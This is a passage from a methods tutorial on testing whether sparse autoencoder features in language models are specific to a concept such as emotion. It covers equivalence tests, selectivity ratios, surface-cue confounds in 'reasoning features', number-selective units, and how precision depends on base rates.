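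Researchers often mistake a non-significant effect for no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) estimates that about 81% of the articles in ten psychology journals that discussed a non-significant effect may have made this mistake.

### Two one-sided tests

No experiment on a sample of texts can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is smaller than a stated margin Δ. *Equivalence testing* does this by starting from the opposite assumption, that formality changes the unit's value by at least Δ, and trying to reject it. Because the change could go in either direction, there are two tests. If *F* is the observed formality effect, the tester computes

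$$t_L = \frac{F + \Delta}{SE} \qquad t_U = \frac{F - \Delta}{SE}$$

Two one-sided tests can show that an effect lies within a margin of ±Δ. One tests whether the effect is above −Δ, and the other tests whether it is below Δ. If both are significant at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

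Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, illustrates the method with a study in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgments. A replication with 184 people found group averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With an equivalence margin of 0.384 points, the larger *p*-value from the two one-sided tests was 0.004, so the replication could reject effects at least that large in either direction.

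A formality effect can differ from zero and still be within the margin. These invented results use a margin of 0.10 and the same standard deviation of 0.3:

| Texts per level | Observed formality effect | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.05 | Within the margin, no effect detected |
| 450 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.09 | A real effect, but within the margin |
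| 450 | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.19 | A real effect, not shown to be within the margin |
| 20 (feature A) | 0 | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.19 to 0.19 | Undetermined |

If the test for specificity required a non-significant formality effect, feature A would pass and the second unit would fail, even though the evidence for specificity is much better for the second unit.

If a sparse unit does not fire on any of the 20 neutral texts, its standard error in those cells is zero, and its response there seems to fall within any margin, however small. But a unit that fires on 14% of such texts has a 5% chance of not firing on any of the 20, so the tester should also estimate an upper limit on how often the unit might fire.

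### Choosing and defending the margin

What counts as "specific" depends on the margin, so the tester has to justify it and fix it before seeing the results. Other fields choose margins in several ways. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* (2025) uses a margin of 0.19 standard deviations, the lower end of the lowest confidence interval in an earlier meta-analysis.

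When there is no theoretical or practical basis for choosing an equivalence bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. With 100 texts per level and 80% power, that is 0.414 standard deviations, or about 0.12 for feature A. This bound reflects the experiment's limits, but a formality effect of 0.12 is nearly a third of the emotion effect, and few readers would call such a feature specific to emotion.

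For a feature, the margin is better expressed as a share of the emotion effect, because calling it an "emotion feature" implies that emotion affects its activation most. A tenth of the emotion effect would be 0.04 here. The choice of a tenth is a judgment that a stricter reader may reject, so the report should state the margin wherever it states the conclusion. Margins in standard deviations are harder to compare across stimulus sets, because if one set is twice as variable as another, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations allows twice as large a formality effect in raw activation.

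### What a narrow margin costs

Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of texts needed at each level when the true effect is zero:

$$n = \frac{2(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2}{(\Delta/\sigma)^2}$$

For tests at the 5% level with 90% power, both *z* values are 1.645. A margin of 0.04 is 0.133 standard deviations, so the test needs about 1,220 formal and 1,220 informal texts. A margin of 0.1 needs about 195 per level, and a margin of 0.2 needs about 50. Detecting the emotion effect of 0.4 with the same power takes about 13. If formality has a small true effect of 0.02, half the 0.04 margin, the test needs about 3,850 texts per level.

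Using matched scenarios reduces the number of texts needed. If the scores of a scenario's four versions have a correlation of 0.5 and formality has the same effect in every scenario, the number halves to about 610 texts per level, or 305 scenarios. If the formality effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test needs about 370 scenarios. Running that many texts through a language model is quick, but people still have to check them.

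A feature can respond to formality even when formality has little or no main effect on it. For example, formality raises feature C's value by 0.4 in emotional texts and lowers it by 0.4 in neutral ones, so the main effect is zero. To show specificity, the tester therefore needs to test formality separately in emotional and neutral texts. With independent texts and a margin of 0.04, this takes about 1,220 texts for each of the four combinations of emotion and formality. No correction for multiple tests is needed because both tests must succeed, but this requirement lowers the chance of success from 90% to about 81%.

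### "Emotion is significant, formality isn't"

Many claims of specificity rest on comparing the *p*-values of two main effects, which is as misleading as comparing those of two simple effects. Suppose a unit in the 40-text design has an emotion effect of 0.20 (*p* = 0.04) and a formality effect of 0.17 (*p* = 0.08). Only emotion is significant at 0.05, but the effects differ by just 0.03. The standard error of this difference is 0.095 × √2, or 0.13, so the difference is not evidence that the unit responds more to emotion. If both true effects were 0.19, each would be significant about half the time, and in about a quarter of experiments only emotion would be significant.

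Gelman and Stern described the general problem in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). The problem can arise even when the *p*-values are much further apart than 0.04 and 0.08. Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares 0.005 with 0.2. If these *p*-values come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

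The mistake is common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (2021), Nieuwenhuis and colleagues examined more than 500 neuroscience articles and found the mistake in about half of those with a factorial design. A decade later, the rate in neuroscience had not changed, at least in studies where sex was one of the factors. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* (2019) gives an example involving a claim of specificity. Researchers found that the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game of trust (*p* = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game of risk (*p* = 0.98). They concluded that oxytocin affects trust "specifically", without testing whether the two effects differed.

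In a two-by-two design with equal cells, the right comparison is simple. Subtracting the formality effect from the emotion effect cancels two of the four cells and leaves

$$E - F = \bar{x}_{\text{informal, emotional}} - \bar{x}_{\text{formal, neutral}}$$

A *t*-test on these two cells therefore tests whether emotion has a larger effect than formality in these texts. If formality lowers the unit's value, the tester compares the formal emotional texts with the informal neutral ones instead. Even if the difference is significant, showing that formality has little effect still requires an equivalence test.

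### How strongly the texts vary each dimension

Both the comparison and the equivalence test depend on how different the texts are. Suppose raters score texts for emotion and formality on seven-point scales, and a unit's value rises by 0.1 for each point on either scale. If the emotional texts score 4 points above the neutral ones, but the formal texts score only 1 point above the informal ones, the effects are 0.4 and 0.1. The unit looks four times as responsive to emotion because the tester's texts differ four times as much in emotion as in formality.

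Researchers can use the ratings from the manipulation check to match the differences in emotion and formality, or to divide each effect by the difference that produced it. However, a point on the emotion scale is not directly comparable to a point on the formality scale. One way to make them comparable is to have raters score a broad sample of natural texts and express each difference in standard deviations of those scores. The comparison then shows how the unit responds to emotion and formality relative to how much each varies in ordinary writing.

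A negative finding also needs evidence that the texts could have produced a positive one. If no other unit in the same SAE responds strongly to formality on these texts, the candidate's lack of response is little evidence that it is insensitive to formality. If other units do respond strongly, the manipulation clearly affected the model's activations, but as Lakens notes, a different manipulation might still reveal an effect. For example, a unit that does not respond to contractions and slang might respond to honorifics.

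### A selectivity ratio and its interval

Dividing the formality effect by the emotion effect gives a *selectivity ratio*, which is 0 for a unit that responds to emotion but not formality and 1 for a unit that responds equally to both. The inverse ratio, emotion over formality, is less useful because it becomes very large when the formality effect is near zero.

The ratio needs an interval, because both of its parts are estimates. When the two effects have the same standard error and independent errors, as they do in a balanced design with equal variances, *Fieller's method* includes every ratio ρ that satisfies

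$$(F - \rho E)^2 \le t^2\, SE^2\,(1 + \rho^2)$$

where *t* is the usual critical value. For an emotion effect of 0.4, a formality effect of 0.1 and 40 texts, the ratio is 0.25 and its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.90. The formality effect could be nine-tenths as large as the emotion effect. With 1,220 texts per level, the interval shrinks to between 0.19 and 0.31. If the emotion effect is not significant, the interval has no finite limits, which is reasonable, since the tester might be dividing by zero.

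Checking that the 90% interval for the ratio of the other dimension's effect to the emotion effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1 amounts to an equivalence test with a margin of one-tenth of the true emotion effect, so the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the emotion effect beforehand. The estimates must come from the confirmation set, because the discovery set exaggerates the emotion effect and makes the ratio too small. For sparse scores, resampling whole scenarios and recalculating the ratio each time is safer than Fieller's formula, as long as the emotion effect is clearly above zero.

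### Number-selective units in vision networks

*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) treated a non-significant result as evidence that a unit in an image-recognition network did not respond to picture style. A unit counted as number-selective only if picture style and its interaction with number had no significant effect. Nasr and colleagues took this rule from studies of neurons in monkeys and humans. They used three styles of picture because more dots normally cover more area. The first style had dots of similar size, the second kept total area and spacing constant, and the third placed varied shapes within the same overall outline.

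Each unit that passed responded most to one particular number. A small classifier using these units' activations was 81% accurate at judging whether two pictures had the same number of dots, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can emerge from learning to see, without any training on number.

The rule is weak because its result depends on the number of pictures. Suppose a unit has a difference of 0.05 between two styles and a standard deviation of 0.3, and ignore the interaction. With seven pictures per combination of number and style (112 per style), the difference would reach *p* < 0.01 only about 9% of the time, so the unit would usually count as free of style effects. With 100 pictures per combination, the difference would reach that threshold about 98% of the time, so the unit would almost never pass. The rule is too lenient in small experiments,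 and in very large ones it excludes units whose style effects are trivial. An equivalence test with a fixed margin avoids both problems.

This complicates Zhang and Wu's finding that the selective units disappeared as they added pictures. In the network they trained to count, making object sizes 50% more variable also left no selective units at 100 pictures per combination. Yet the network still chose the right number out of 16 for 64.2% of these pictures, down from 95.6% on pictures like those in its training, so it clearly still had information about number.

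*CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) found a sharper mismatch with 16,000 computer-generated images of everyday objects. Only 0.05% of units passed the rule in a network trained on number, which classified number well, compared with 0.39% in a network trained only on objects, which classified number poorly. Brandes and colleagues suggest that number is spread across many units. That may be right, but with so many images the rule would also reject a unit that responded almost entirely to number and very slightly to image type.

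Researchers also disagree about what the selective units in untrained networks mean. Zhang and Wu treat them as a sign that the analysis is faulty, while *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) cites them as evidence that number sense comes from built-in mechanisms. The number of selective units can't settle this, because it depends so much on the sample size. The strength of their selectivity is more informative. Cho and colleagues compared a trained network with an untrained one and found that the trained network's selective units were more sharply tuned, with a selectivity index of 0.948 against 0.569.

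*Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) used a harder test, replacing the dots with photorealistic scenes. Brandes and colleagues report that the units that had seemed number-selective with dots could not identify number in these scenes better than chance, and that leaving those units out improved predictions from the rest of the network. Controlling area, spacing and outline had therefore not shown that the units were specific to number outside the dot pictures. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in a brain-imaging study, where the preferred number at a given place in the brain changed with the size of the items. The paper suggests that such places may represent a mixture of number and size.

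## Testing whether surface cues explain the response

A unit can pass every test described so far and still respond only to certain words, such as "crying", if those words are common in the emotional texts in both the discovery and confirmation sets. A *surface cue* is a word, phrase or format that tends to accompany a concept and can activate a feature even when the concept is absent.

The most thorough study of this problem is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Several research groups had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. Step-by-step solutions are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a unit that only detects "wait" would look like a reasoning feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested how often this happens.

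### Inserting cue words where there is no reasoning

The study covers six models and 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking measure. In each configuration, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages from the Pile, cut them to 64 tokens, and scored every SAE unit by its maximum activation. They kept the top 100 units (78 in one configuration, where no others met the minimum requirements), ranked by Cohen's *d* in all but two configurations. In the 14 main configurations, the average *d* of these units ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 texts per condition.

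For each candidate, they listed the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning passages. They then inserted a few of these into Pile passages and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or inserting one three-token phrase, and classified the unit by its largest response:

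| Class | Increase in activation (*d*) | *p*-value | Share of candidates, main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | | 10–55% |

The first three classes together make up 45% to 90% of the candidates, the figure given in the paper's abstract. That figure includes units with small effects. These effects are unlikely to be noise, because with 500 texts per group chance moves *d* by only about 0.06. But a unit with a *d* of 0.2 may still respond much more strongly to reasoning than to the inserted words.

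Ma and colleagues report activation values for one configuration. The candidates averaged 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, so inserting a few tokens closed 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the gap between medians closed by only 36%. A few units with very large activations probably dominate the averages. Judging by the averages, the candidates were also already quite active on ordinary text.

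The results depend on the SAE as well as the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that features that fire on a single word and its variants were 46 times as common in GemmaScope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B, as in LlamaScope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B. But the insertion test gave the opposite ranking, with 43% to 46% of candidates at least weakly token-driven in Gemma 2 9B and 67% to 83% in Llama 3.1 8B. Counting single-word features cannot replace the insertion test, because a feature can depend on a family of words rather than a single one.

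A response to an inserted word doesn't prove that the feature detects only that word. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on prompts about a class, such as fish, that never name it. When the researchers gave the model the word "fish", 23 of the 32 most active features were also among the 32 that fired most often on the prompts about fish. The same feature can evidently respond to a word and to a context that implies it. To distinguish such a feature from a word detector, the tester has to remove the word from the prompt while keeping the concept.

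### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, try to refute the claim that their context-dependent candidates were reasoning features. They tested up to 20 candidates from each main configuration, 248 in all. They gave Gemini each candidate's top tokens and some passages that activated it strongly, and Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the candidate detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

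A text without reasoning counted as a *false positive* if the unit's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a *false negative* if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

Gemini classified none of the 248 units as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 units it examined in the other eight configurations. In the paper's statistics, which cover 153 units, three-quarters of the searches ended within two rounds.

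One of the rejected units, number 13167 in Gemma 3 4B, fires on the "I" in "First, I need to", including in "First, I need to catch my breath." It had passed the insertion test, probably because the test inserted phrases of at most three tokens and this cue is longer. The label "context-dependent" therefore means only that the cues tried so far did not explain a unit's response.

Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. One supposed false positive describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and checking which tyre looks low. That is simple practical reasoning, so a reasoning feature should fire on it. One supposed false negative replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a plain statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. The paraphrase keeps the topic but drops the planning, so low activation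 may be correct. Independent raters who hadn't seen the activations could have caught both problems.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering study, adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered questions. They tested the top three candidate features from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, each at twice its maximum activation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Several of these losses are large, although the abstract describes the changes as minimal. An intervention this strong may simply have damaged the model.

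Other studies report gains. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified such features in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* and raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2%. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of 7 percentage points. Neither gain rules out a surface cue, because a feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could raise scores by leading it to check its work.

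### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect these results. Suppose every reasoning passage contains the same cue, while the reasoning itself varies from passage to passage. They model the activation vector as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where **v**₁ is the direction of the cue and **g** is random variation spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with a total variance of 1. Each of those directions then has a standard deviation of only *b*/√(*k* − 1). With a sparsity penalty of λ, the best sparse code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

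If *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the code subtracts 0.2 from the size of each coordinate. The cue goes from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. If the reasoning varies over 4 directions, each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the code keeps about half of the reasoning's total squared size. If it varies over 100 directions, each has a standard deviation of 0.1, so most of these coordinates become zero and the code keeps only about 1% of the total. The cue and the reasoning contribute equally to the original vector in both cases, but in the second the code keeps almost nothing except the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

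The result assumes that different passages of reasoning share no direction except the cue's. If the language model had a direction for "revising a plan" that was active whatever the wording, the penalty would preserve it as easily as the direction for the word "wait". The theoretical model also uses a fixed, ideal dictionary and leaves out how an SAE learns its directions. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, and it can't show that real SAEs lack reasoning features.

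### Whether the standard is too strict

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it must not fire on text that merely contains phrases associated with reasoning, and its activation must stay stable when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. A feature that responds strongly to backtracking in any wording still fails the second criterion if it also responds, even weakly, to a stray "wait".

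That is a fair standard for monosemanticity, since such a unit does respond to something other than reasoning. It is too strict for the weaker claim that the unit responds mainly to reasoning. That claim depends on how strongly the unit responds to the cue compared with the concept.

The search for counterexamples is also strict because three false positives are enough to fail a unit. Gemini could write 50 candidate false positives in ten rounds. If a unit responded wrongly to 10% of them, and the attempts were independent, the search would find at least three false positives 89% of the time, so the unit would usually fail. With an error rate of 2%, the search would find at least three only about 8% of the time, so a unit can pass in principle. However, Gemini also gave the final verdict, and no unit in the study passed. Showing that the procedure can recognise a good feature would require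 running it on a feature known to be good.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide evidence that SAE features can detect backtracking without its usual cue words. They illustrate the problem with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which is backtracking without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which has the word but no backtracking. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, alongside ordinary SAEs that encode one token at a time. After they removed the cue words, features from one of the passage-level SAEs still detected 66% of backtracking, compared with less than 5% for the ordinary ones. Showing that the features are specific to backtracking would also require testing them on texts that contain the cue words but no backtracking. Still, the difference between the two kinds of SAE suggests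 that some of the failures come from training on single tokens.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features chosen by contrasting two sets of text. They do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread over many features. Their choice of texts narrows the conclusion further, since mathematical solutions and web pages differ in much more than reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 units for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Many of the candidates were probably specific to one dataset, and better-matched texts might have produced better candidates.

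### Topic against surface form

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an informal post by one author on the forum LessWrong, instead keeps the content fixed and changes its form. It uses 688 texts in 241 matched sets, which fall into seven categories. One set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B with ready-made SAEs.

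For each combination of topic and form, the author looked for "specialists", units with an activation of at least 5 on many of that combination's texts but on few texts about other topics. The author measured the overlap between two lists of specialists by their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five units have a similarity of 1/9 (0.11) if they share one unit and 2/8 (0.25) if they share two. The average similarity between forms of the same topic was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialists. The author concludes that specialists detect form more than meaning.

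The comparison across all SAE features gave a different result. Texts on the same topic had more similar feature vectors than texts on different topics, with cosines of about 0.50 and 0.14 in GPT-2 Small. For Gemma, the post gives 0.83 and 0.70 in one place and 0.93 and 0.80 in another, but same-topic texts are more similar in both sets of figures. This would fit with models spreading information about meaning over many features.

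Both findings are tentative. Lists of five can differ by chance when many units have nearly equal scores, so low overlap doesn't rule out a unit that responds to the topic in every form. Shared vocabulary could also explain much of the similarity within topics. For example, "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan" count as two forms, although they differ only in the pronoun and verb. The Spanish, French and German forms in the "non-English" category differ far more than the forms in the other categories.

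### A procedure for any dimension

The same tests work for emotion, formality or any other dimension. The tester first lists the tokens on which the candidate feature is most active in the discovery set, excluding those that occur fewer than about five times. The list should also include phrases, including longer ones than Ma and colleagues used. A second list shows which words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) computes this list for formality, sentiment and topic features by multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores. The two lists can differ, and the tester should take the cues to insert from the first.

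*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) describes a measure that can help to decide which candidates need the closest checking. It estimates how much each token in the preceding context influences the unit's activation, converts these influences into shares and takes their entropy, which is higher when the influence is spread more evenly over the context. In random pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven reasoning feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher value 73% to 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful for screening, but not to determine what any single unit detects.

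Next, the tester inserts the top tokens into neutral texts. Ma and colleagues compared altered passages with unaltered ones, but any out-of-place word might change a unit's activation. A better comparison is the same text with an equally common, unrelated word in the same position. The inserted word must also leave the text neutral. Adding "crying" to a story about a house sale may make it sad, and a response would then not be evidence against the emotion label. The tester also rewrites emotional texts without the top tokens, and raters check that the new versions are as emotional as the originals.

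Insertion and rewriting together supply the missing cells of a crossed design with emotion and cue as factors. Here are four example texts of 11 words each, with the average activations of three invented units:

| Emotion | Cue | Example | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | I have spent the whole evening crying alone in the kitchen. | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | I can't face walking past her empty chair in the kitchen. | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
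| No | Yes | The onions I chopped had everyone crying in the kitchen today. | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No | No | The carrots I chopped had everyone snacking in the kitchen today. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In ordinary writing, emotion and the cue usually occur together, so an uncrossed test mostly compares the first row with the last. The differences are 0.7 for P, 0.8 for Q and 0.7 for R, so all three units look like emotion features. The full design shows that P detects the word "crying". Q responds mainly to emotion, with an average effect of 0.6 for emotion and 0.2 for the cue. R fires only when the word appears in sad text.

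Unit R shows why inserting the cue is not a sufficient test. The cue has no effect on R in neutral text, so R would pass the insertion test as context-dependent, but it does not respond to any emotion expressed without the cue. The tester should therefore report two simple effects. The effect of emotion in texts without the cue has to be large, and the effect of the cue in neutral texts has to fall within a margin fixed in advance. Adding formality as a third factor makes eight cells, and each simple effect then needs enough texts of its own.

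Removing one cue may leave others, such as "empty" in the second row. The tester can list the top tokens again from only the texts that lack the first cue, then repeat the test with the new tokens on fresh scenarios. A language model can then search for counterexamples, as long as the tester fixes the number of attempts beforehand, has raters check each text without seeing its activation, and reports the share that succeed. If none of 50 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 6% for texts written in that way. Running the same search on a known word detector shows whether the search can find counterexamples when they exist.

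## Why specificity within a stimulus set is weaker than monosemanticity

A unit might fire on both emotional writing and closing brackets in computer code. In a formality-by-emotion design, it could average 0.9 on emotional texts and 0.1 on neutral ones, in both registers. Because the texts contain no code, its scores would be the same as those of a unit that responds only to emotion. The *F* values, the equivalence test and the selectivity ratio are calculated only from those scores, so they can't distinguish the two units, however many texts the design has.

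Neither the confirmation set nor the inserted surface cues can show whether the unit also responds to code. The confirmation set follows the same design as the discovery set, and the tester takes the cues from the discovery texts, which contain no code. The unit is therefore specific to emotion within the design without being monosemantic.

### Inputs outside the design

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that belong to it, and a unit as the set of inputs on which it fires. A unit *separates* a concept if the two sets match within the tested data. It *approximates* the concept if they also nearly match over a wider space of activation vectors, including vectors that the tested data never produced.

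Specificity within a stimulus set is a much weaker claim than monosemanticity. A unit with a plain ReLU fires on every vector on one side of a flat boundary, however far the vector is from that boundary. For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.2, −0.4) and a bias of −0.3 has a value of 0.5 on the vector (2, −1, 0.5). On (0, 5, 0) its value is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, although this vector is more than 90 degrees away from the first. If no stimulus produces a vector like (0, 5, 0), the tester will never see this response. The model may never produce such a vector on real text either, so the geometry shows only that such responses are possible. Measuring how often they occur requires texts outside the stimulus set.

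Researchers found this problem before SAEs became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron could seem to encode one concept when the sentences came from one dataset and a different concept when they came from another. Someone with only the first dataset would have had no reason to doubt the first interpretation.

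Adding unrelated texts helps, but a few dozen are too few to show that the unit rarely fires on them. If the tester adds 40 random web pages and the unit does not fire on any of them, the 95% upper limit on its firing rate for such pages is still about 7%. The usual shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of texts, gives 7.5%. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pages. The limit also applies only to the kind of text sampled. If the 40 texts are all recipes and news reports, the test gives no information about whether the unit fires on code. Random sampling can miss code too. If 1% of pages contain code, there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 does.

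Another response is to add dimensions to the design. Ten dimensions with two levels each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so ten texts per cell would make 10,240 texts. A *fractional* design needs fewer texts because it uses a chosen subset of the cells, and 16 cells are enough to estimate ten main effects if there are no interactions. But the design still covers only the ten dimensions that someone thought of, which probably would not include "contains a closing bracket in code".

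### False alarms when the concept is rare

Stimulus sets usually contain as many emotional texts as neutral ones. Equal cells are best for estimating effects, but they give a misleading idea of *precision*, the share of a unit's firings that are on emotional text. If the unit fires on a share *c* of emotional texts and a share *f* of other texts, and emotional texts make up a share π of all texts, then

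$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of emotional texts and 1% of the others. Its precision depends heavily on how common emotional texts are:

| Share of texts that are emotional | Firings on emotional texts, per million texts | Firings on other texts, per million texts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
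| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

When the same unit activates, emotion is present 99% of the time in a balanced set, but only 8% of the time where emotion occurs once in 1,000 texts. Emotion in general is more common than that, but a narrower concept such as grief for a pet may not be.

To reach 90% precision in the last row, the unit could fire on at most 0.01% of the other texts. Confirming such a low rate would take about 30,000 non-emotional texts, and the unit could not fire on any of them. Real units can come close to this standard. Bricken and colleagues' figures imply that their Arabic-script unit fired on at most about 0.03% of all other tokens. However, they could check so many tokens only because a computer can recognise the script.

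### Less specific at weak activations

For concepts that a computer can't recognise so easily, Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They took four SAE units from Claude 3 Sonnet, which they had labelled Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each unit they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to score how well the label fitted the text. Templeton and colleagues defined four scores:

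| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text on which the unit fires |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the words nearby |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

The scores were consistently high where the units fired strongly and fell as the activations weakened. The bridge unit fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit unit fired weakly on instructions for choosing the right holes when fitting mechanical parts.

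Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a unit may respond most to central examples and less to related ideas. The SAE may have failed to disentangle two features, or interference between directions that are not exactly at right angles may produce faint responses. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low values. A tester can make the label accurate by ignoring values below a threshold if weak activations are mostly interference, but if the label is wrong, the threshold will only hide the evidence.

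Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about weak activations because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that rounding small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. These are good reasons to accept the labels as descriptions of strong activations. But a mean over all the tokens of a text also includes the weak activations, and there can be many more of them.

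Templeton and colleagues chose these four units because their meanings were straightforward, so the results don't describe a typical unit. Randomly chosen units were also more specific than neurons, though. Opus scored only text on which a unit had fired, so the scores can't show where a unit fails to fire on relevant text.

Another unit they investigated shows how much a label can change when researchers try new kinds of input. The unit fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on misspelled English prose, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it was not limited to typing errors in code either. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.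 A design that compared only misspelled and correct Python programs would have supported a much narrower label.

### Coverage and absorption

A unit that fires only on emotional text may still fail to fire on most emotional text. Templeton and colleagues found such failures harder to measure than specificity, because it is difficult to write texts about a concept without bias and a unit may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge unit had the highest average activation of any unit.

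Tian and colleagues test a unit without using labels, by asking a language model for new passages like the ones that activate it. In preliminary experiments, they also gave the model an automatic description of the unit, and the new passages then activated the unit less often. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general. A tester who writes texts to fit the label "emotion" should expect the same problem. If few of those texts activated the unit, that would show that it doesn't respond to emotion in general, but it might still fire reliably on a narrower kind of text.

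Coverage also tends to fall as SAEs get larger. Units fired on an average of 92% to 94% of the new passages in SAEs with about 65,000 units for Gemma 2 2B, and 85% to 87% in SAEs with about a million units. These averages exclude 51% of the units in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the larger ones. Tian and colleagues included a unit only if they found 15 passages that activated it in two million tokens, and if it still fired on at least 90% of those passages after they were shortened to about 21 tokens. The results therefore describe fairly common units that need little context, and the excluded units may well do worse.

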